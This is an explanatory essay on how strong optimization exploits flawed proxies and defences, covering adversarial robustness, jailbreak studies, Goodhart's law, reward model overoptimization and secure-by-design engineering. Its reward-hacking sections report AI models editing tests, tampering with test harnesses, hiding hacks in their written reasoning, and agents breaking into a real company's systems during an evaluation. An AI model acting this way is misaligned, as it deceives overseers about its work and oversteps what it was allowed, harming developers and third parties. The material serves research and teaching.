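The uneven layout works best for the expected sparks. It saves 30 trees in an average fire but doubles the worst loss. It is also more sensitive to mistakes in the south, where one tree growing in the firebreak would let a fire burn all 600. Carlson and Doyle call this combination *highly optimized tolerance*, meaning a design copes very well with the disturbances it was built for but is extremely sensitive to flaws and unexpected disturbances.

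Engineers can reduce this sensitivity by accepting a lower average yield. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* adds to the forest model a risk-averse designer who accepts higher average losses to avoid the largest fires. Carlson and Doyle stress that their forest doesn't represent any real system. The forest model also can't show how often hardening an AI model weakens it elsewhere.

### Models that ignore changes that matter

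Image classifiers provide direct evidence that protection against one kind of attack can make another kind easier. Adversarial training rewards a classifier for giving the same answer after any change to an image within a set limit, but such a change may turn the image into a picture of something else. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes to a handwritten digit that would make people relabel it while the classifier kept its old answer.

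One classifier was proven to give the correct original label for 87% of the test digits under any change that moved no pixel by more than 40% of the brightness range. Changes within this limit can turn some digits into others, which makes the original label wrong. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered automatically within the limit, and on 12% of those that people altered by hand, which is no better than guessing.

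In these tests, people gave a new label to 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of those altered by hand. The classifier therefore agreed with people about as often as a program that never changed its answer. It behaved as the proof guaranteed, but the guarantee covered images that people now read as a different digit.

A smaller limit wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 has size ε*. If the limit is above ε*, the classifier has to label that 5 as a 3, but with a limit below ε* it may still misread the digit after a larger change that people would consider harmless, such as moving it slightly to one side. Both errors would disappear if designers had a measure of distance that always put images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure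 is as hard as classifying every image correctly.

They found that training even for limits below 10% of the brightness range made classifiers more vulnerable to these changes than undefended ones. They used handwritten digits because classifiers for other image tasks couldn't resist such large changes. The attacked CIFAR-10 photographs that people relabelled suggest that the problem extends beyond digits.

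### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Defenders can reply that these studies set an unreasonable standard. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that such an attacker can break can still stop many weaker ones, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unskilled attackers. Carlini himself said in his talk that his field may have chosen too hard a problem in trying to defend against an attacker who knows everything about the model and can change any pixel.

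The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, provides the best evidence that deployed systems have become harder to attack. The institute's experts looked for *universal jailbreaks*, attacks that work across many forbidden requests. They tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological weapons and similar dangers. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than 7 hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long.

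The experts still broke both systems, as they have every system they have tested. The improvement is also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the institute reports that jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also reports that times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours.

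More capable models weren't much harder to attack. The institute found that scores on a difficult science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It attributes the gains in resistance mainly to the effort companies put into defences, including extra training and separate programs that monitor conversations.

Adding layers can help less than expected. Two detectors that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss only 1 in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but an attacker looks for inputs that both miss. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences for image classifiers and found that they were not significantly harder to beat than their individual parts. The institute's results are more encouraging because the times rose after companies added layers, but they don't show how much each layer contributed.

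The effort an attack takes also depends on whether each attacker has to find the weakness themselves. The expert who broke the earlier system in 10 minutes used a weakness that was already public, while breaking the later system required finding a new one. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the next person may need only a few minutes. A company that runs the model on its own computers can fix the weakness and ban accounts that keep attacking it. Once the company releases the model's weights, it can do neither, and users can also switch off any separate monitoring.

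Nasr and colleagues point out that cryptography also relies on making attacks difficult, but breaking it would take more resources than any real attacker has. A day on a cluster of graphics cards or seven hours of an expert's time is far below that level. A defence that takes this much effort to break may be enough against spam, where a company can tolerate some failures and most attackers will look for an easier target. It is much weaker protection if a single success could help somebody make a biological weapon. The institute therefore argues only that stronger safeguards can delay misuse while governments and companies prepare for it.

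## Strong selection without an opponent, and the dispute over AI training

The people who attacked KataGo, Wi-Fi and chatbots wanted them to fail. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Coral claims that selection is enough to cause such failures, even without hostility. If she is right, a search without an opponent should also produce outcomes its designers never considered. There is evidence on this from electronic circuits, insects and, since about 2022, language models.

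### A circuit that nobody designed

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had a computer design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip, an experiment he described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). The chip was a grid of simple logic cells that a computer could rewire by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

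A circuit with a clock could time the tones, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts in less than five nanoseconds, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts about 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson used a *genetic algorithm* that started with 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each string into the chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the program made the other 49 by mixing and mutating strings, favouring those with high scores. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, it had a circuit whose output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. It had run about 250,000 tests, while there are some 10^542 possible strings.

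To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze their outputs and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse. One cell's own result wasn't used anywhere in the circuit, yet freezing it severely degraded performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

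Chip designers treat a logic cell as a switch that is either on or off, and they avoid connections that would make this untrue. The genetic algorithm had no such rule, so it kept whatever raised the score, including connections that made the cells behave like the analogue amplifiers they physically are. Rowhammer attackers also exploit physics that the design leaves out, but they search for it deliberately.

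The circuit worked throughout the 10 °C range in which it had evolved. It began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, and again when he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit's score fell by only about 7% when he moved it to another part of the same chip, where another circuit from the final generation was almost perfect. Thompson proposed testing future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages, so that a circuit would have to work on all of them to score well.

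In a 2017 article for the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of MIRI describes another evolved circuit, which failed more plainly. The researchers Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. The winning circuit instead used tracks on the circuit board as a radio, picked up an oscillating signal from the test equipment, and played it back. It passed the test but would presumably have stopped working anywhere else.

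Selection on living things can have similar results. The essay *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations that had few adults. Some of the resulting populations laid fewer eggs or took longer to mature, as one might hope. Others ate more of their own eggs and larvae. Wade had selected for a low number of adults, and cannibalism was one way to get it, even though the insects weren't working against him.

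### The optimizer's curse

The best of Thompson's first 50 circuits held its output at 5 volts whatever the tone, so it could not distinguish one tone from another. It ranked first because noise in the measurement gave it a score slightly above zero.

The decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Suppose every option has a true value v and a score s = v + e, where e is a random error. The values and errors are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody who sees only the scores picks the highest. Because v and e vary equally, each contributes half of a high score on average.

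With a million options, the highest score averages about 6.9, but the option that gets it has a true value of only about 3.4. The other half of the score is error, even though the scoring isn't biased towards any option. The highest true value among the options averages about 4.9, but the searcher usually picks a different option from the one that has it.

If the values have variance σ_v² and the errors have variance σ_e², the average true value behind a score s is

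s × σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

Anyone who knows the two variances can use this formula to correct the scores, and the correction may change which option scores highest. Suppose σ_v² is 1. Option A scores 4 on a precise test with an error variance of 0.25, and option B scores 6 on a crude test with an error variance of 3. The corrected scores are 3.2 for A and 1.5 for B.

The curse is fairly mild when errors are normally distributed. An option picked at random has an average true value of 0, so choosing the option with the highest score is much better than picking at random, and searching more options improves the result.

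### When a few errors are enormous

A normal error larger than 6 occurs about once in a billion options. Many real scoring systems make very large errors more often than that. The simulator that scores wing shapes might be slightly wrong about most of them and extremely wrong about one in a million, because of a bug that ordinary shapes don't trigger. Statisticians say such errors have a *heavy tail*.

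If the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t² for any t above 1, then one error in a hundred is larger than 10, and the largest in a million is typically around 1,200. Nearly all the true values still lie between −5 and 5, so they have almost no effect on which option scores highest.

| Number of options | Average true value of the winner, normal errors | Average true value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
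|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

With heavy-tailed errors, searching a hundred times as many options makes the winner's true value about ten times smaller. With a million options, the winner is practically no better than a random pick, even though the winning score keeps rising as the search grows.

In this example the search is useless but not harmful. It would be harmful if high scores came from sacrificing what people wanted, as when a program gets the highest score for speed because it skips its safety checks.

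### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure is a proxy, a score that people use in place of what they want. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) reviews the several kinds of proxy failure that researchers have distinguished.

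| Variant | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score includes error, and selection favours the error | The best of a million noisy scores |
| Extremal | The score is a good guide in the usual range but not at the extremes that selection reaches | Sweetness is a fair guide to ripe fruit but a bad guide to a healthy diet in a sweet shop |
| Causal | The score and the goal normally go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other | Holding a match under a thermometer to warm a room |
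| Adversarial | Somebody who knows how another party optimizes exploits it | Owners of power stations timing their maintenance to push up prices that a known formula sets |

Manheim's example of the adversarial variant is the energy company Enron, which legally manipulated electricity prices. The other three variants need no opponent. Manheim splits the extremal variant in two. In one version, the proxy leaves out a factor that comes to dominate under strong selection. In the other, the system changes its behaviour past some threshold, as the Millennium Bridge did when the crowd grew large enough.

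The heavy-tailed example is regressional by its cause, because the error has nothing to do with the true value. In practice it looks more like the extremal variant, since the score is a useful guide among ordinary options and worthless among the highest-scoring ones. The distinction matters to an engineer because correcting the scores removes the disappointment when errors are normally distributed, but doesn't help when the search's winners all come from a bug in the scorer.

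### Training against a learned judge

Researchers can use language models to watch a proxy fail as selection becomes stronger. To train these models, companies often collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. The reward model is a proxy for the people, and the companies adjust the language model to produce answers that the proxy rates highly.

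In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues measured what happens when language models are optimized too far against a reward model. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the team used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models to imitate it, optimized language models against the imitations, and tracked the gold model's scores.

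They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which shows how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the original model. Picking the best of n random answers gives a divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of a million gives only about 12.8. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score after reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

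where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. The score rises at first, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and then falls. At e times that distance, or about 2.7 times, R(d) is back to zero and all the improvement has gone. The imitation's rating can keep rising in the meantime.

Independent normal errors would have let the true score keep improving, so its decline suggests that the imitation was systematically wrong about the unusual answers that training reached. The experiment doesn't show when human ratings would have fallen, since the gold judge was also a model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for how the result depends on the amount of preference data.

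Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge. The same formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape remains open. The training also favoured long answers, and correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

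### Reward hacking in current models

Developers now train many models on tasks that a program can check, especially coding, where the model gets a reward if its code passes a set of tests. *Reward hacking* means getting the reward without doing the task. For example, the model might edit the tests or write code that works only on the tested cases.

A pass-or-fail test can't produce an error of 1,200, but selection can still favour hacks. In a simplified example, a model hacks in 1% of its attempts and works honestly in the rest. The hack always passes, and honest work passes half the time. If each round of training multiplies each approach's share by its success rate, the ratio of hacks to honest attempts doubles every round. Hacks make up more than half of attempts after seven rounds and 91% after ten.

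By the same arithmetic, a monitor that catches and fails 60% of the hacks should be a lasting remedy, because hacks would then pass less often than honest work and their share would shrink in every round. Making hacks rarer at the start, say 0.1% instead of 1%, would only delay their takeover by about three rounds.

Hacking rates vary widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models that could use tools took such shortcuts:

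| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 83.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, which may have left it less restrained. On harder versions of the tasks, it and OpenAI's o1 tried to change the constraints they were given. The two best models in the table never took a shortcut, so a model can be capable without hacking, at least on these tasks.

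More recent models have done worse on other tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) checked runs on five sets of tasks for confirmed violations. Among models released before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the violation rate usually rose from one release to the next. The researchers call this a descriptive trend and warn against treating it as a property of the models. Some tasks offered more opportunities to cheat than others, and the runs differed in whether a model could reach the internet or the project's version history, where it might find the answer.

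In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

### What has reduced it

*Countdown-Code* (2026) compared remedies on a small model with seven billion parameters. The model had to solve number puzzles but could also edit the files that checked its answers. Every remedy brought hacking below 20%, but they differed in how much they interfered with honest work:

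- A penalty for hacking let the model's real performance recover and keep improving. Every hack in this environment required editing a file, so a simple comparison of the files before and after was enough to detect it.
- Removing examples of hacking from the data used before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero for the whole run. The model's true score reached about 0.78 out of 1.
- *Inoculation prompting* tells the model to use the loophole during training and drops that instruction afterwards. It nearly eliminated hacking in later use, but preserved less of the model's real performance than the other two.

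The penalty worked in an environment where the detector could catch every hack, but developers of ordinary coding agents don't have such a detector. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) examined agents' work on software tasks for behaviour that could earn a pass without a proper solution, in an environment that its developers had already hardened. Agents interfered with the tests in about 4% of runs and with the system that ran the tests in about 8%. In 30% of runs, they fitted their code too closely to the tests they could see, which doesn't require editing any forbidden file.

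All of these behaviours had below-average pass rates. Agents passed 60% of tasks overall, but 52% of those where they overfitted to the visible tests and 41% of those where they interfered with the testing system. In the simplified model above, behaviour with a below-average pass rate should become rarer with training. But agents may take shortcuts mostly on tasks they find hard, where a shortcut could still be their best chance of passing. The developers evidently didn't think hardening was enough, because they also added a monitor that reviewed each run during training.

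Telling a model not to hack has worked less well. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four small and medium-sized models on coding tasks with known loopholes. All four learned to hack. When the instructions prohibited hacking, it still appeared, but later and less often. This would be expected if the prohibition lowered the starting share of hacks without changing the reward for them.

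The models' written reasoning often concealed the hacking. One model's reasoning correctly identified the tricks as reward hacks but described using them as a way to prevent reward hacking. In a second experiment, the instructions didn't mention hacking, and the information about the testing system came from documents used earlier in the models' training. All four models hacked again. The concealment rate was about 30% for two models and nearly 100% for the other two, although nobody had rewarded concealment. These experiments show how readily training reinforces the use of a loophole when a model has been given information about it. They are weaker evidence of how often a model would find one unaided, because the researchers had supplied that information.

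### Whether alignment needs security reasoning

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Researchers disagree about whether it resembles computer security, where a flaw that never matters in ordinary use can be fatal.

In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky says that AI safety and computer security have much in common because an AI smarter than its designers may find ways to optimize that they didn't foresee. Soares develops this argument in an article for the Future of Life Institute. Code can contain a dozen flaws that are harmless in ordinary use, but an attacker may find and combine them all. Similarly, an AI searching a huge number of possible plans can reach strange situations, because the highest-scoring plans are often extreme. Soares doesn't assume that the AI is hostile. He thinks that trying to outsmart a hostile AI would be hopeless, so researchers have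 to avoid creating one.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejects the comparison. He argues that training doesn't adapt to defeat a defence the way an attacker does. If a method produces an AI with good values in 99% of cases, using it won't cause gradient descent to change and defeat it. Pope agrees that a misaligned AI could become an adversary and that users already attack chatbots, but he doesn't think either fact makes the training process adversarial.

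Pope also argues that pretrained models often infer what people meant from incomplete instructions. A language model trained on very little text tends to learn superficial shortcuts from a small set of examples, but it becomes more likely to learn the real grammatical rule when trained on much more text. If this continues, better models should need less protection against misunderstandings.

He also doubts that experience in security is a good guide to machine learning. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a neural network, or add together the changes from two separate rounds of training, and the network often still works. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol would usually ruin it. The comparison shows that networks tolerate many arbitrary changes, but image classifiers that also tolerate many arbitrary changes can still fail completely when someone chooses the change.

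Pope's 99% argument is sound for failures that strike whole training runs at random, but it doesn't carry over to a reward that is wrong about 1% of behaviour, because training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. His answer would be to avoid rewarding bad behaviour, which he admits isn't easy. The practical disagreement is therefore partly about how accurate a reward has to be when a strong search is optimizing it.

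### Where the pressure might come from

Some researchers who accept that training isn't an enemy still expect adversarial pressure from the finished system. Many designs have one part that proposes plans and another that rates them. If the rating part overvalues some bad plans, a planner that looks for the highest rating will tend to find them. On this view, the AI doesn't have to want to deceive anyone, since it would only be choosing the plan it rated best.

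Others reply that a sensible agent wouldn't plan like this. Suppose an AI has learned to value diamonds, but a certain kind of fake would also fit its idea of a diamond. Training rewarded it for thinking about geology and mining, never for looking for gaps in that idea, so it would have no particular reason to start. Defenders of the first view answer that the AI may come across the fakes while looking for easier ways to get diamonds, especially in surroundings unlike those it trained in.

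KataGo provides some evidence that a planner can work well even when it relies on flawed ratings. More search makes KataGo a much stronger player, even though the network that rates its moves has serious errors. However, KataGo's training kept checking those ratings against the results of finished games, and an AI that plans a company's strategy would get much slower and less reliable corrections.

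In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave and colleagues argue that the pressure comes from the training setup itself. They point out that most alignment proposals use helper models, such as reward models, to train or check the main one. The main model gets a higher reward whenever it finds an answer that the helper overrates, so training selects in part for exploiting the helper. The "adversary" may just be the ordinary procedure that adjusts the main model's weights.

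This account usefully distinguishes between methods. Gleave and colleagues rated the risk as high when a helper supplies the reward and low to medium when the main model only imitates human examples. They also rated it low to medium when helpers only inspect a finished model, since the model gains nothing in training by fooling them. Some pressure returns if developers keep changing the training until the inspection gives a good result. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, as is their estimate of a 20% chance that anyone will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society.

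*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues more broadly that learning itself is the source of pressure. Designers rely on assumptions, for example that a model can't learn a certain harmful skill from its training data. If that assumption is false, a better learner is more likely to acquire the skill, so the designers would be safer with a weaker one. A commenter objected that false assumptions can cause harm whether or not the system discovers them, as a badly designed aircraft control system shows. A system might also discover a false assumption and do nothing about it. Both objections seem right, so the argument applies only to assumptions that become more dangerous as the system learns more.

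### What each side predicts

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, fixing one loophole should help only until the search finds another, and more capable systems should fail in stranger ways. Manheim describes a similar pattern called the *nearest unblocked strategy*, in which a system obeys a restriction at first and gets around it once it can search harder. If Pope is right, hacking should decline as rewards and pretraining improve, and a fix that works should keep working as training continues.

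The results on reward hacking support parts of both predictions. The use of loopholes spread through training without any opponent, and prohibitions delayed but did not prevent it. The rising violation rates on the five sets of tasks also fit the first prediction, if the rates reflect the models themselves and not just their opportunities. In support of the second prediction, the penalties in *Countdown-Code* remained effective throughout the training run, and two capable models completed the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* without using any exploits.

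The model that described its own hacking as prevention is a problem for Pope's argument about pretraining. It apparently understood what people wanted and hacked anyway to get the reward, so a better grasp of instructions wouldn't have solved the problem. The same experiment supports his argument about rewards, since the training rewarded the hacks it produced.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object to the pessimists' case as a whole. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The three run an AI company and so have a commercial interest in the answer, but their complaint is reasonable about the book's larger claims. The two sides disagree most about systems much more intelligent than the people checking them, and no experiment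 has yet tested such a system.

The narrower claim about selection is easier to test. Researchers could train models of several sizes against a monitor known to miss one rare kind of hack, without telling the models about the gap. Soares's argument implies that larger models and models trained for longer should find the gap more often. Pope's argument implies that good pretraining should keep most models from looking for it.

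## Designs that remove failures instead of blocking attacks

A monitor that misses one kind of cheating, or a filter that misses one kind of attack, is vulnerable to any search that can find the gap. Designers can patch each gap as it turns up or change the system so that the weakness no longer exists. In the dialogue from MIRI, Coral calls the first approach *ordinary paranoia*, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. People with what she calls a *security mindset* do this too, but they also look for the assumptions that safety depends on and try to remove them.

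### Seven keys to one file

Coral's example is the file where a computer stores its users' passwords. Anyone who reads it can log in as any user. An ordinary paranoid programmer might hide the file in a specially protected part of the disk. This works only if nobody finds a way to read that part, and the code protecting it may have more bugs than most because programs use it less often.

Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and a thief can look for that too. The programmer could encrypt that key, hide the next key somewhere else, and go on until there are seven. Amber feels that this would be silly but can't explain why.

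Suppose a thief has an independent 10% chance of getting into any one hiding place. The file and seven keys take up eight places, so he would get everything only once in 100 million attempts. But there may also be a flaw that lets him read the whole disk directly. If the chance of such a flaw is q, and the chance of getting into one hiding place is p, his chance of getting everything from n places is

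q + (1 − q)pⁿ

The table starts with q at 1%. In the last column, the code for hiding each key adds 0.2 percentage points to q, because Coral warns that this code may contain the bug that exposes the disk.

| What the thief needs | His chance if q stays at 1% | His chance if each key adds to q |
|---|---|---|
| The file | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| The encrypted file and one key | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| The encrypted file and two keys | 1.1% | 1.5% |
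| The encrypted file and seven keys | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Extra keys can't bring the risk below q, and with these numbers seven keys are worse than one.

Coral's solution is to store hashes instead of passwords. A *one-way hash* is a function that is easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets only hashes, and typing one into the login form doesn't work because the computer hashes it again.

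A thief who has stolen password hashes can still hash common passwords and look for matches. Programmers make this harder with a *salt*, a random string that the computer stores beside each hash and combines with the password before hashing it. Two people who both choose "password" then have different hashes. Checking ten million common passwords against a million accounts takes ten million calculations without salts and ten trillion with them. Checking them against a single account still takes only ten million, so a salt does little to protect someone with a weak password if the thief is targeting them specifically.

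Hashing replaces the assumption that nobody can read the password file with the assumption that nobody can reverse the hash function. The second is safer because experts have spent years attacking the standard functions, and because a bug elsewhere on the computer can't make it false. Coral would still keep strangers from reading the file, in case somebody secretly breaks the hash. She also admits that a thief might read a password from memory just after the user types it.

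### The email address that the senders didn't own

Airlines and other companies often send emails they don't want answered. Some gave a return address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. A man registered the domain and began to receive the replies. He also received bounced emails, some of which contained the original text, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

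The companies presumably considered a stray reply a *harmless failure*, an error that doesn't hurt anyone. They could have worked out what mail might go to the address and realised that some of it was sensitive. Or they could have avoided using a stranger's domain even though they saw no danger in it. MIRI quotes the blog Freedom to Tinker on this case: "The first way protects you if you're clever; the second way always protects you." "Always" is a little strong, since bank statements could still pile up in a mailbox at the company's own domain, but far fewer people could read them there.

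The developers of OpenBSD apply the same principle to crashes. They treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole, even if nobody has shown that it can expose data. They reason that a crash proves the code doesn't work as they believed, so they can't be sure what else it might do. The policy takes effort, and it didn't uncover the crash bug that remained in OpenBSD for 27 years. But attackers later exploited the "harmless" flaws that Dullien lists, which is a good argument for the policy.

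### Whether the two mindsets differ only in degree

Amber objects several times that hashing is only a cleverer trick than hiding keys. Coral accepts that the boundary between the two kinds of design may be fuzzy but thinks they come from different ways of thinking. Her other example is a website that requires a capital letter, a digit and a punctuation mark in every password. The rule stops people from choosing "rainbow", so they choose "rA1nbow!", which is not much harder to guess. It also rejects long phrases that would be very hard to guess. A better rule would estimate how hard each password is to guess.

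Coral also suspects that many people can't learn the deeper skill, but her only evidence is her own experience. Schneier thought the security mindset was harder to teach than technical knowledge, though he said so while praising a university course that tried to teach it. Many real failures could have been prevented without rare talent. For example, one maker of prepaid electricity meters forgot to protect the tariff, and ordinary paranoia would have been enough to prevent that.

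Amber is probably right that the difference is one of degree, since hashing also rests on an assumption. But an engineer choosing between two designs doesn't need to settle this. He can list what has to be true for each design to be safe, then ask how likely each condition is to stay true when somebody tries to make it false.

### Programming languages that prevent memory errors

A program written in C or C++ can write past the end of an array or use memory after releasing it. The image decoder that NSO attacked and the FFmpeg bug both involved writing outside the proper memory. Programmers have tried to find such mistakes one at a time for decades. *Memory-safe* languages prevent most of them from having any dangerous effect. In Rust, the compiler tracks which part of the program may use each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after its release. The finished program also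 checks every array position and stops if one is out of range. A programmer's mistake then leads to an error message or a crash instead of a weird state.

Google has supported Rust in Android since 2021. It has used memory-safe languages mainly for new code and left most old code as it was. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that this quickly lowers the risk of the whole system, even though the old code still has bugs. People have had years to find and fix bugs in old code, so new code probably contains a large share of the bugs that remain.

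Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to the security firm ThreatDown, and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% between 2019 and 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

Vander Stoep also compares the two kinds of code directly. Android had about five million lines of Rust with one known memory-safety vulnerability, which Google fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. A single case is weak evidence of the true rate, but even if four or five more had gone unnoticed, Rust's rate would still be around 900 times lower. A bigger problem is that people have searched the old code for much longer, so the Rust figure will probably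 rise.

Changes written in Rust at Google spend about 25% less time in review, and the company rolls back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Teams may pick Rust for different kinds of work, which would affect this comparison, though Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers.

Replacing existing code is the hard part. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026) describes how Google added one Rust component to its phones' modem software, which still includes tens of megabytes of C and C++ code. The worst flaw fixed by Android's November 2026 security update was a memory error in a C++ file with a 2017 copyright notice. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) explains that an attacker might be able to use the flaw to run code on a phone without any action by the owner. About 44% of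 active Android devices run versions too old to get the fix.

Rust's guarantee also doesn't cover code that programmers mark as "unsafe", which operating systems need for some operations that the compiler can't check. Unsafe code makes up about 4% of Android's Rust code, and the vulnerability that Google caught was in it. Memory safety also doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes. The telnet server that accepted a command option as a user name could have had the same flaw if it had been written in Rust.

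### An operating system kernel with a proof

A *kernel* is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. In 2009, researchers at the Australian institute NICTA finished a machine-checked proof that the C code of a small kernel called seL4 does only what a formal specification allows, whatever programs ask it to do. So no request can make the C code overflow an array or crash. Later proofs showed that a program can't read or change another's data without permission. For some processors, researchers also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

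Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in seL4, and verifying its C code revealed another 144. In a later American defence project, professional attackers started with full control of the Linux system that handled an unmanned helicopter's camera, but they couldn't get past seL4 to the rest of the mission computer.

The seL4 kernel has only about 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing it took about two person-years, while the proof took about eleven, plus nine more for general tools and methods. Developers must also repair the proof when they change the code. Linux has tens of millions of lines, so nobody could verify all of it this way. Designers who use seL4 keep the kernel small and run everything else, such as device drivers, as ordinary programs with limited permissions.

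seL4's guarantee assumes that the hardware works as the model describes, that a small amount of start-up and low-level code is correct, and that attached devices can't write to arbitrary parts of memory. Rowhammer breaks the first assumption, and the proofs about reading data don't cover timing leaks such as Spectre. In 2018, seL4's developers had to change the version for Intel processors because of Meltdown, a flaw related to Spectre. The kernel also enforces whatever permissions the system's builder grants, even unsafe ones.

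### Classifiers with a guaranteed radius

*Randomized smoothing* gives image classifiers a weaker guarantee than seL4's, but it works for networks far too large to verify the way seL4 was. It can use any classifier, usually one trained on noisy images. The method makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label the classifier gives most often.

The noise has a standard deviation of σ for every colour value. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the photograph shorter than

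r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and r is 1.16.

The proof works because changing the photograph only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud overlaps with the original one. In the worst case, the copies that looked like cats all lie on the side that the cloud is moving away from. Even then, a change of length d leaves the share of "cat" answers at

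Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. In the example, the share falls from 99% to 91% for a change of length 0.5, to 63% for a change of length 1, and to 50% at 1.16, where "cat" could lose its majority. This calculation needs no information about the network or about how the attacker searches, so a defence can't pass by hiding its gradients.

Estimating p takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each photograph and accepted a 0.1% risk that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p might be slightly below 1, which limits the radius r to about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. More noise allows a larger radius but makes photographs harder to recognise.

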